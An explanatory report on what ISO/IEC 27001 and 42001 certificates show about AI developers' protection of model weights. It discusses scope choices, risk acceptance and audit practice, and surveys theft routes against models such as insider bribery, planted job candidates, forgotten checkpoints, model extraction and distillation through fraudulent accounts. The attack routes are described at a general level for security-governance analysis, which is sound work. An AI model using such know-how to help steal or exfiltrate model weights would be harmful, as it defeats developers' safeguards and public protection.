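# ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as evidence of how AI developers protect their models

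## What are these certificates, and what are they asked to prove?

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for how an organisation manages information security and the development and use of AI, respectively. A company can hire an outside firm to audit it against either standard, and the firm issues a certificate if it passes. Many AI developers now hold one or both certificates. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025.

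Anthropic (2025) described its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. The company listed four elements of that framework: policies and processes for building AI in an "ethical, secure and accountable manner", testing and monitoring of how the systems behave, information for users, and clear roles and oversight. The auditor was Schellman Compliance, which was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Anthropic put the certificate in its Trust Center, an online collection of such documents, and hoped it would give "further assurance to our partners and the public" of the company's commitment to AI safety.

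Anthropic described what Schellman validated as a framework. Security appears as one of three adjectives, and Anthropic did not mention the files that make up Claude or anyone who might try to steal them. Still, a customer or an official who reads "independent validation" may well take the certificate as a sign that Anthropic is hard to steal from. Whether they should depends on what a thief would be after and on what kind of evidence a certificate is.

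### Model weights and their theft

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model produces good answers. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without the developer's involvement. Weight theft means copying them without authorisation, whether by an outside hacker, an employee or a state.

Someone who steals a model's weights pays to run the model but not to train it, and training accounts for almost all the expense. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought it might be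 possible to work that out from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, nobody is there to refuse a request or notice a pattern of misuse, because the developer's monitoring runs on the developer's own service. This is why RAND treated weight theft as a possible matter of national security as well as a commercial loss.

RAND knew of at least one leading AI model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked permanently. It cited press reports from 2023 and 2024 about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Although a developer can change a stolen password, it has no way to recall a leaked model file.

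Weights are easier to defend in one respect, because they are a discrete object that a company can keep in a few well-guarded places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. Frontier models also run to terabytes, so a copy being stolen should be easier to spot than an email. The two kinds of loss are easy to confuse. In a case recalled in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets, a category much wider than weights.

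A model's weights usually exist in many copies. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Engineers make backups, and a researcher may copy a model for a week's experiment and forget to delete it. RAND listed such stray copies as a separate route of attack, because the security team may guard the main copy closely without knowing that the others exist. RAND listed 38 routes in total, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery, candidates planted in job interviews and armed break-in.

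### Distillation

Much of the public argument about stolen AI in 2026 has instead concerned distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies named six companies but accepted that distillation also has ordinary, legitimate uses.

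Distilling a model means sending it questions and training another model on its answers, without accessing the original's weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival who distils a model gets an imitation, whereas someone who copies the weights has the original. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, that models made by covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Distillation also requires a good deal of training, which at scale takes advanced chips, as Anthropic pointed out, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model.

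Official language tends to blur the distinction between copying a model and mimicking it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* analyses a bill before the US Congress called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Despite its title, the bill is aimed at the use of fraudulent accounts to extract a model's capabilities. RAND also included distillation among its 38 routes, because its study covered mimicking a model as well as copying it.

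What RAND calls model extraction is a borderline case, because the attacker also sends queries but uses the answers to calculate the weights themselves. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way (the embedding matrices, tables of numbers that connect words to the model's internal workings). The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. If it worked, it would be weight theft, since the attacker would have the weights.

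The distinction matters to anyone weighing a certificate because distillation and copying require different defences. Anthropic's listed defences against distillation were tools that detect suspicious traffic, stricter checks on who opens an account, and the sharing of warning signs with other companies. The main defence against copying is to control which people and programs can read the weight files. A developer could control that access perfectly and a competitor could still distil its model through the public service. Distillation of a certified company's model is therefore not evidence that its weights have leaked.

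### A private audit with a public result

The simplest way to convince outsiders that the weights are safe would be to publish the defences. Developers reasonably avoid doing so in any detail, because a document that set out which machines hold the weights, who can read them and what sets off an alarm would be most useful to attackers. RAND accepted that companies hold information about their security that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". It also recognised that if a theft could harm people far outside the company, one security team's idiosyncratic view has consequences for a public that never gets to examine it.

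In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and would take an expert to interpret, but that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Their proposed solution draws on older industries, above all finance, where an independent auditor reads the confidential records and publishes a conclusion that investors can use.

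ISO certification has this basic structure and the advantage of already existing. Brundage and colleagues propose a much more demanding kind of audit, in which auditors with deep access would check a developer's specific claims about safety and security, including those about model theft, and publish their reasoning along with their verdict. They report that this kind of auditing did not yet exist at the start of 2026.

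Readers who cannot see the evidence behind a certificate cannot judge whether the auditor assessed it well, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the company. They may also expect too much of the certificate. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the "expectations gap": the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. A security certificate seems at least as open to that misreading, because "certified" is easily taken to mean "secure".

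### Certifying a management system

Under both standards, the auditor examines a management system. ISO's formal definition is reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Management system*. In plain terms, a management system is the connected parts of an organisation through which it sets policies, objectives and the processes for reaching them, including its structure, roles, responsibilities and planning. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an information security management system (ISMS), and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an AI management system (AIMS). According to the summary accompanying Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a company must establish, maintain and keep improving its AIMS.

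ISO's guidelines for auditors allow a management system to cover the whole organisation or only certain identified functions or sections. Two developers can therefore hold certificates under the same standard after audits of quite different parts of their business.

ISO's *Conformity assessment* distinguishes certification from testing and inspection. Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Testing determines an object's characteristics, as when a laboratory analyses a blood sample. Inspection is a regular check that a product, such as a fire extinguisher, still meets its criteria. Products can also be certified, but under separate rules. For schemes that cover AI products, processes or services, ISO (2025) points to another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. An ISMS or AIMS certificate is not a finding about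 Claude, or any other model, as a product.

Suppose a developer has a rule that only twelve engineers may read the full weights of its best model. An auditor of the management system would check who made the rule, who reviews the list of names, and whether records show that the reviews take place. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack it under agreed terms, would try to read the weights without being on the list. The auditor could be satisfied that the process is well run even if the tester found a forgotten server with no password. Brundage and colleagues draw the same contrast and argue that active attack is often the best way to assess security, because real intruders look for gaps between documented measures and combine small weaknesses.

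Penetration tests have their own limits. A tester who gets in easily has shown that the defence is weak, whereas a tester who fails has shown much less, since a state with more money and patience might still succeed. And there are dangers that an orderly management system is better placed to catch than a week of simulated attack. The stray checkpoint is one. No tester can be sure of stumbling on a copy that nobody remembers, but an organisation that keeps track of what it holds, and makes a named person answerable for each item, has a fair chance of finding it. So it would be wrong to dismiss evidence about management as beside the point. It bears on theft indirectly, by making it more likely that somebody has chosen sensible defences and kept them up, and it leaves open how strong those defences are. (RAND has a scale for strength, with five security levels set by the most capable attacker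 a system could probably stop.)

### Who vouches for whom, and who pays

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, does not certify companies, although people often describe a company as "certified by ISO". It writes standards, in this case jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and certification bodies such as Schellman issue the certificates. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* makes clear that ISO does not approve these bodies either. Accreditation bodies do that, by assessing whether a certification body is competent and impartial. ANAB does this in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom. According to European Accreditation, each member state of the European Union has exactly one accreditation body, which can accredit many certification bodies. The accreditation bodies belong to an international organisation, Global Accreditation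 Cooperation, which recently took over from the International Accreditation Forum.

According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, accreditation is voluntary, and a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. But if a body is unaccredited, nobody in the chain has checked the auditor. This matters because "to trust the certificate, one must trust the certifier," as ISO (2024) says on its page about the rules for firms that certify security management.

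Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate came from an accredited certification body, Schellman, but the accreditation was recent. ANAB had granted it only in September 2024, less than four months before Anthropic's announcement, and Schellman was the first firm to receive it from ANAB (Schellman, 2024). Anthropic's certificate was also one of the first of its kind. ISO did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for making audits of AI management systems consistent, until July 2025. The general rules for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, were already in place, so this timing does not suggest that the audit was poor.

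The company that wants the certificate chooses a certification body and pays it for the audit. The certification body in turn pays an accreditation body to assess it. ISO earns money by selling the documents. The rules for certifying security management cost 196 Swiss francs, and those for AI management cost 159. The system is supposed to benefit people who read the certificate, but they pay nothing and have no contract with any of these organizations.

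An auditor whose client pays the fee has a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues recall the case of Enron, the energy company whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million from Enron for audit work and $27 million for consulting, some of it on arrangements that it then had to audit. In the ISO system, accreditation works against this incentive. A certification body that certifies a client without proper scrutiny may keep that client's fee, but it risks the accreditation on which all its other fees depend. The strength of this deterrent depends on how closely the accreditation body checks, which the reader also cannot see.

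The certificate eventually reaches a customer, an investor or an official as a short document with the names of the two organisations that vouch for it. These readers have not seen the audit and do not know how the developer stores its models, but they want to know whether someone could steal them. What can they reasonably infer about weight theft from the certificate alone?

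## What do the two standards require of a company?

ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to decide which information it is protecting, work out what could go wrong, choose safeguards and keep checking that they work. The current edition dates from 2022. India's national version, *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Management Systems — Requirements* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), reproduces the international text without changes. The requirements fill about ten pages, in clauses 4 to 10, and Annex A lists 93 safeguards, known as controls.

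To claim conformity with the standard, a company must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 (ISO/IEC, 2022, abstract). It selects only the controls it needs from Annex A, and must explain why it left out the rest. According to the introduction, outsiders can use the standard to assess whether a company can meet "the organization's own information security requirements", so the company is judged largely against requirements it sets itself.

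### Choosing the scope

Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to identify the internal and external issues that affect its security, the parties with a stake in it, such as customers and regulators, and what those parties require. The company also decides which of those requirements its information security management system (ISMS) will address. A 2024 ISO/IEC amendment, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Amendment No. 1 to IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022*, requires every company to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. The clause has no similar requirement about hostile states, criminal gangs or dishonest employees.

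The company then has to set and document the scope of its ISMS. It must consider the issues and requirements it has just identified, and where its work depends on other organisations, such as a cloud provider. The clause does not require the scope to include the company's most valuable information. A developer could include the service its customers use and leave out the research cluster where it trains its next model.

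The choice of scope affects every later step, because the company only has to assess risks to "information within the scope". If the weights of an unreleased model are outside the scope, the company can leave them out of the risk assessment and still conform fully.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for the ISMS. The company's leaders have to set a security policy, provide the resources, and decide who will report to them on how well the system performs.

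### Assessing and accepting risk

Clause 6, the core of ISO/IEC 27001, requires a company to write its own risk criteria, including which risks it will accept, before it rates any risk. The company then identifies how information within the scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone might read it, alter it or make it unusable. Weight theft is a loss of confidentiality, so a developer whose weights are in scope must consider it to meet the standard.

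Each risk needs a risk owner, a person who answers for it. The company assesses what would follow if the risk came true and how realistically likely that is, and uses the two to determine a level of risk. It then compares the level with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. Companies usually keep the results in a table called a risk register, though the standard doesn't use that term. The standard also doesn't prescribe a scale for scoring risks. It requires a company's repeated assessments to give consistent and comparable results, but this doesn't extend to other companies' assessments, so the same score can mean different things at two companies.

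ISO describes information security risk in terms of threats that could "cause harm to an organization", and the clause on risk assessment does not mention the public. This gap matters more for frontier models than for most information, because much of the harm from a stolen model might fall on people outside the company. A company is free to count that harm, and a law or contract may require it to.

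After assessing its risks, the company decides how to treat them. ISO's definition of treatment covers several different responses. The company can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that causes it, for instance by not keeping old checkpoints. It can make the event less likely or less damaging. It can share the risk through a contract or insurance, although an insurer's payment would not recover a stolen model. Or it can retain the risk "by informed choice", meaning it understands the risk and does nothing more about it.

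The company works out which controls its chosen treatment needs and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any. It then draws up a treatment plan. The risk owners approve the plan and formally accept the residual risk, which is the risk that will remain once the plan is in place. The company has to keep records of the process. The standard sets no upper limit on the risk that an owner may accept.

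### The Statement of Applicability and the 93 controls

In its Statement of Applicability, the company lists the controls it considers necessary to address its risks, explains why it included them, records whether it has implemented each one, and justifies leaving out any of the 93 controls in Annex A. A developer worried about someone copying its weights over the network might include control 8.12, data leakage prevention. If it writes all its own software, it might exclude control 8.30, outsourced development. It might also add a control that Annex A lacks, such as a rule that two people must approve any export of weights.

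The SoA can list a control that the company has not yet implemented, because the document has to record "whether the necessary controls are implemented or not". A reader who saw only a list of control numbers could easily miss this. Few outsiders see even that list, since the standard requires the company to produce an SoA but not to publish it.

The controls fall into four themes:

| Theme | Controls | Examples that bear on weight theft |
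|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | An inventory of information with an owner for each item; rules on access; security terms in supplier contracts |
| People | 8 | Background checks; confidentiality agreements; a way for staff to report suspicious events |
| Physical | 14 | Entry controls; continuous monitoring of premises; secure disposal of storage equipment |
| Technological | 34 | Limits on privileged access; logs; monitoring for unusual behaviour; deletion of information no longer needed |

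Several of these controls would help against the attack routes RAND listed. The inventory and the deletion rule apply to stray checkpoints, and background checks should catch some of the candidates a rival or a state tries to plant.

But each control is only a sentence or two long, and its strength usually depends on a decision by the company. Background checks must be proportional to business requirements, the sensitivity of the information and "the perceived risks". Access restrictions must follow the company's own policy on access. Control 8.12 requires measures against leakage on systems that handle sensitive information, without specifying how much data may leave or how quickly an alarm should sound. One developer could meet it with a commercial scanning tool that looks for credit card numbers in emails, and another with hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the building.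 (The fit between these controls and the systems that train AI models is a further problem.)

ISO's definition of a control includes a warning that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A company may choose a sensible control and implement it as planned, and the control may still not stop an attack.

### Keeping the system going

Clauses 7 and 8 cover carrying out the plan. The company must provide enough resources, make sure the people whose work affects security are competent, and keep its documents under control. ISO27001security, a website about this family of standards, lists 14 items of documentation a company needs for certification, including the scope, the security policy and the SoA.

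The company must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. The second trigger could be more useful for a frontier developer. Training a far more capable model makes the weights more attractive to steal, which looks like a significant change even if every server and password stays the same. But the standard does not define "significant", so the company makes that judgement too.

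Clause 9 requires the company to check its own work before and between any outside audits. Internal auditors, whom the company must choose with objectivity in mind, examine whether the ISMS meets both the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether the company has implemented and maintained it. Top management then reviews the system, taking into account the audit results, trends in past failures, the latest risk assessment and progress on the treatment plan. After a proper review, senior managers cannot plausibly deny knowing about a risk in the register. The clause requires audits and reviews at "planned intervals" but sets no minimum frequency.

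Under clause 10, a company that finds a nonconformity must correct it, look for the cause and consider whether similar failures exist elsewhere. If an engineer came across a forgotten checkpoint on a server that all staff can read, the company would have to lock the server, find out why the checkpoint was missing from its inventory and check whether there are others like it.

### Two developers, one risk

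Neither clauses 4 to 10 nor the 93 controls describe an attacker that the company has to withstand. Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, show how much this leaves unspecified.

Both companies train large models and include the weights in their scope. Each lists "theft of weights" in its risk register. Both happen to score risks by rating likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Both let a risk owner accept any risk that scores 8 or below. Birch also lets its chief executive accept a higher score for a year at a time, with written reasons.

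| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed thief | A criminal gang that wants a ransom | A state intelligence service that wants the model |
| Score before treatment | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Treatment | Hardware login keys, a short access list, encrypted storage, alerts on large transfers | All of Alder's measures, plus a separate network for the weights, a hard limit on outgoing data and deeper background checks |
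| Score after treatment | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The head of infrastructure | The chief executive, for one year |

Both companies can conform to ISO/IEC 27001, because each has risk criteria, an assessment, a risk owner, a treatment plan and a signed acceptance of the remaining risk. Birch would be much harder to steal from, yet its register shows almost twice as much remaining risk because it assumed a much more capable thief. Someone who compared the two scores without knowing these assumptions would wrongly conclude that Birch is less secure.

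Alder cannot assume whatever it likes about threats, because Clause 6 requires it to assess the "realistic likelihood" of each risk, and one of the Annex A controls is to collect and analyse information about threats. If Alder's files contain reports of state hackers breaking into AI companies, a risk register that mentions only criminals looks hard to defend. But Alder could fix the register without adding any security measures. It could add an entry for state attackers, rate the risk as high, record that a full defence would be too expensive or would slow its research too much, and have a suitably senior person accept the risk. How hard an auditor would press Alder on this depends on how the audit works.

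Developers do make such choices about which attackers to defend against, in what order and when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer's plan to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors". The developer promised these measures only if and when it saw evidence that its models were proficient in certain dangerous areas. The review scored the policy zero for quantitative thresholds on this kind of protection. A developer could use the same plan as its risk treatment in an ISMS, and the vagueness of "eventually" would not in itself breach clause 6.

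### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is again an unchanged reprint of it. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 both use the clause numbers, headings and core wording that ISO's management-system standards share. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for applications built on language models, describes the two as siblings under a common template. The AI standard does not extend the security standard, and a company can be certified under either one alone.

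As under ISO/IEC 27001, the company sets the scope of its AIMS, writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, selects controls, produces an SoA, and carries out internal audits and management reviews. "Designated management", rather than individual risk owners, approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. If the scope covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part, so the head of one division might fill the role. The company must also monitor and measure the performance of its AIMS, but it may decide exactly what to measure, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

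ISO/IEC 42001 adds a requirement that the company determine its roles in relation to the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. The standard's examples include AI producers, such as developers and testers; AI providers, who offer AI products, services or platforms; and AI customers, including users. These roles can affect which requirements and controls apply, and how extensively. A frontier developer probably has all three roles, since it trains models, sells access to them and uses them in its own work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may be only a customer and have no weights to protect, but it can seek certification under the same standard.

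The AI standard also covers a wider range of harms. A company's AI risk assessment must consider the potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. The company must also carry out separate AI system impact assessments, which examine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people, and use the results in the risk assessment. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on these impact assessments, with sections on benefits and harms, system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

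ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a developer to consider the theft of its models. A developer could reasonably treat whatever a thief might do with a stolen model as foreseeable misuse and assess the harm to society. That would seem to fill the gap in ISO/IEC 27001, whose clause on risk assessment does not mention the public. But the AI risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 only has to identify risks that help or hinder the company's AI objectives. The company chooses those objectives, and security is one of eleven possible objectives listed in a non-binding annex. ISO/IEC 27001, by contrast, requires a company to consider the loss of confidentiality for everything in scope.

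The controls show the same priorities. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38, in nine groups:

| Subject of the controls | Number |
|---|---|
| Policies on AI | 3 |
| Internal organisation | 2 |
| Resources | 5 |
| Impact assessment | 4 |
| The life cycle of an AI system | 9 |
| Data | 5 |
| Information for interested parties | 4 |
| Use of AI systems | 3 |
| Suppliers, partners and customers | 3 |

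As with ISO/IEC 27001, the company does not have to use all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. Of the 38 controls, 25 require the company to document something, such as a policy, a data source, a deployment plan or the results of an assessment. The word "security" does not appear in any of the 38. One control covers keeping event logs, which could help an investigator after a theft, but its guidance is about checking that the AI system behaves as intended.

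ISO/IEC 42001 mentions theft by name only in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls. "Model stealing" appears there twice, as a threat to consider when documenting a system's design and as one to identify while the system is in operation. Both times it is listed with data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (working out private training data from a model's answers). The standard does not define the term, but it presents all three as threats specific to AI, which suggests attacks that exploit the way models work, such as reconstructing a model from its answers to queries, more than ordinary theft of files from a server. A company must consider this guidance, but it does not have to document or justify its decision to follow or disregard any of it.

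Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends managing security across the whole system, not just its AI components. It notes that a company wanting to address security in a "similar thorough and systematic way" can set up an ISMS under ISO/IEC 27001, but this is optional. A developer with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown that it governs its AI work in an orderly way, with people responsible for it and records of what they decided. That is useful, but it is very thin evidence about locks, logs and access to weights. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate whose scope includes the weights is better evidence of those protections, despite the freedom the standard allows.

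### The case for a process standard, and the missing floor

There are good reasons for a standard not to prescribe one set of defences. ISO/IEC 27001 has to work for a dental practice, a bank and a frontier developer, and any single compulsory set would be too expensive for the dentist or too weak for the developer. Lists of defences also go out of date. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* found minimal new requirements in clauses 4 to 10 between the last two editions, but a substantial reworking of the controls, which went from 114 to 93, with 11 new ones and 56 old ones merged into 24. Because a developer has to reassess its risks whenever its circumstances change, it can treat theft of its model weights as its gravest risk without waiting for the next edition.

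The other advantage is that somebody has to take responsibility for the risks. Organisations are often insecure because nobody has made the necessary decisions, as when each team assumes that another is looking after the backups. Clause 6 makes this less likely by requiring somebody to approve a plan and accept the risks that remain. If someone later steals the weights, there should be a record of who accepted that risk. A fixed checklist would not necessarily achieve this, because staff can complete it without anyone asking whether its items suit the risks.

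A process standard can enforce a demanding target if someone sets one. A developer could adopt one of RAND's higher security levels as its own requirement, and its internal auditors would then have to check against it. If a customer wrote the level into a contract, or a legislature wrote it into law, the company would have to take it into account when planning its ISMS. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares ISO/IEC 42001 with American and European rules, similarly concludes that under ISO/IEC 42001 the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

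The clauses require some management, since a company with no risk assessment or internal audit cannot conform, but they set no minimum strength of defence unless someone supplies a target. This may be tolerable for most commercial information, because a company that guards its own sales figures badly bears most of the loss. But when Alder's head of infrastructure accepts the risk of weight theft, part of that risk falls on people who have never heard of Alder and had no say in the decision. The argument that companies know their own risks best is much weaker in that case.

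Some guidance sets a firmer minimum. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) list steps that they regard as "baseline or minimum expectations" for developers of large models. One is to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. For protecting weights, they refer developers to RAND's five levels. This guidance is voluntary, and it too leaves the developer to set its own thresholds, but RAND's levels specify the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. If Birch announced that it had reached a given level, an expert could assess whether its separate network and background checks would stop that kind of attacker, and might conclude that they would not. The expert could not test conformity to ISO/IEC 27001 this way, because it involves no claim about which attackers a company can stop.

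## How is the audit done, and what stays confidential?

Certification under either standard runs in three-year cycles. A certification body reviews the company's application, audits the company in two stages and decides whether to certify it. Smaller surveillance audits follow in the next two years, and then a renewal audit starts a new cycle. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer that assumed its thief would be a criminal gang, applies for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with all 5,000 of its staff in scope.

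Auditors work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers every kind of management system, and a second standard specific to the subject, either ISO/IEC 27006-1 for information security or ISO/IEC 42006 for AI. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) gave accredited certification bodies until 31 March 2026 to apply the new edition to all their clients, so some certificates now in force began with an audit under the 2015 edition. Most of the audit steps differ little between the two editions. In *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, Watkins (2024), who co-edited the new edition, describes the requirements for conducting an audit as "largely unchanged". The *Management System Checklist* from HKAS, Hong Kong's accreditation body, restates the 2015 rules as questions for certification bodies and adds some local requirements.

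### Application and audit time

Alder must complete at least one management review and one internal audit covering the whole scope before a certification body may certify it. In an *FAQ* on ISMS audits, Gary Hinson, the consultant behind the website ISO27001security, advises companies to wait a few months longer so that they have more records to show. The certification body may not carry out the internal audit itself, because it would then be assessing its own work.

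The certification body uses the application to work out how many days the audit needs, where a day means one auditor working for one day. The main input is the number of people in scope, which now includes freelancers, according to usd AG's *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2025). European Accreditation's *Question 48.5* (2024) gives the example of a company with 150 people at three sites of 50. Its audit takes 13 days if calculated on the total headcount, or 30 days if calculated site by site, at 10 days each. ISO/IEC 27006-1 normally uses the total, wherever people work, so the audit would usually take 13 days. A certification body may add up the sites instead if it documents its reasons and the result is longer.

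The 2007 edition of the rules, reprinted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27006:2007* (2010), has a full table of audit times that includes bigger companies. Its values for 50 and 150 people match those in the 2024 example, so its values for bigger companies are probably still a fair guide. The edition also sets yearly surveillance audits at about a third of the initial audit time and renewal audits at about two thirds.

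| People in scope | Initial audit (days) | Each surveillance audit (days) | Renewal audit (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 13 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 1,500 | 19.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 9.3 | 18.7 |

Alder has 33 times as many people as the company in the example, but its audit is less than twice as long. With eight-hour days, that is about 42 minutes of audit time per person at the smaller company and less than two and a half minutes at Alder. Some of the difference makes sense, because a large company may still have only one risk assessment and one SoA to examine. Auditors also need part of the time for planning and writing up. Under the 2007 edition, they were expected to spend at least 70% of the audit time on site, which for Alder means at least 17.5 days.

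The certification body then adjusts the figure for circumstances such as complex processes or heavy regulation. These adjustments were not designed for frontier developers. The 2007 edition's example of how to rate complexity put any company with more than 100 servers in the top category, so a firm with 200 servers and a developer with 100,000 would have received the same rating.

Other adjustments shorten the audit. The 2024 edition lets a certification body count people who do identical work as fewer people, down to the square root of their number. In European Accreditation's *Question 48.6* (2024), groups of 49 technicians, 49 support staff and 49 service desk staff each count as 7 people, or 21 in total. If 900 of Alder's people answered customers' questions, they could count as 30. Alder's effective headcount would then fall to 4,130, which would shorten the audit by one day. European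 Accreditation restricts the method to simple, supervised work with little effect on the management system, so it should not apply to engineers who handle weights.

A certification body may also allow less time for a mature system or for a client it already knows. UKAS's *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) lists a clause that limits how far the time can deviate from the calculation. A related standard for IT service management limits reductions to 30%, which would take Alder from 25 days to 17.5. European Accreditation's *Question 48.4* (2024) concerns a certification body whose calculating tool gave the full 30% reduction in 95% of cases. European Accreditation rejected the tool as not credible. The case suggests that some certification bodies feel pressure to keep audits short, as one would expect when clients pay by the day and can choose another body.

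Alder could shorten the initial audit further, to 13 days, by narrowing the scope to the 150 people who run its service for customers.

### The auditors

The 2015 rules required each auditor to have at least four years' practical experience in information technology, including two in a security role. The 2024 edition dropped these numbers. European Accreditation was asked whether six months or a year would now be enough. It replied in *Question 49.1* (2025) that there was no set minimum, and that each certification body must decide what experience its auditors need to show the required competence.

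The audit team as a whole must have technical knowledge of the activities in scope. If none of the auditors understands how a training cluster works, the certification body can add a technical expert, who works under an auditor's supervision. One person may serve as the whole team if they meet all the requirements.

Accreditation offers only limited reassurance about this kind of expertise. European Accreditation's *Question 38.1* (2019) confirmed that accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 had no sub-areas for sectors such as banking or nuclear power. It also confirmed that it could be enough for an accreditation body to watch a certification body conduct one audit per accreditation cycle, if the other accreditation rules were met. The accreditation body might therefore watch the certification body audit an insurer and never see it audit an AI developer.

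ISO/IEC 42006 contains general and specific requirements for technical competence in auditing AI management systems, and a mandatory annex on audit time. These audits go through the same stages as ISO/IEC 27001 audits.

The rules on remote auditing have also loosened. Under the 2015 edition, a certification body needed its accreditation body's approval if remote work would exceed 30% of the planned on-site time. TÜV NORD, a German certification body, now tells clients in a notice on the new ISO rules that auditors can do an entire audit remotely, depending on a risk analysis. The audit report has to state how much of the work was remote and how effective it was. An auditor can check access settings well enough over a shared screen, but the doors of a data centre are harder to check that way, and the 2007 edition advised auditors to inspect most physical controls in person.

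### Stage 1 and stage 2

In stage 1, the auditors study how Alder has designed its ISMS and check whether it is ready for a full audit. They read its scope, security policy, risk assessment and SoA, and write a report that they use to plan stage 2. HKAS advises against holding the two stages back to back, because companies usually need time to fix the problems found in stage 1.

Stage 2 is the main audit. The auditors interview staff, read records and look at a sample of controls in use to confirm that Alder "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They might start with the entry for weight theft in the risk register, find the controls the treatment plan lists for it, and check that the same controls appear in the SoA. They could then pick 40 people from the list of those who can read the weights and ask for evidence that each person's access was approved.

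Records matter a great deal at this stage. Hinson says a company should have dealt with at least one security incident, because otherwise it has only a written procedure to show. One company told Hinson that showing its auditor a log of major and minor nonconformities from its own internal audits earned it "a big tick" for managing them.

Auditors can visit a representative sample of a company's sites, chosen partly at random, if a single, centrally managed ISMS covers them all. They must still audit every site with significant risks before certification. A building where Alder keeps its weights should count as one if it is in scope. If Alder rents the machines from a cloud provider, the auditors check that Alder's risk assessment covers the arrangement.

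The auditors also have to judge the risk assessment itself, which matters when a developer has considered only criminal gangs as attackers. HKAS asks certification bodies whether they make clients demonstrate that their risk assessment is "relevant and adequate" for the ISMS. An auditor who knew that state hackers had targeted AI companies would have good reason to challenge Alder's risk register.

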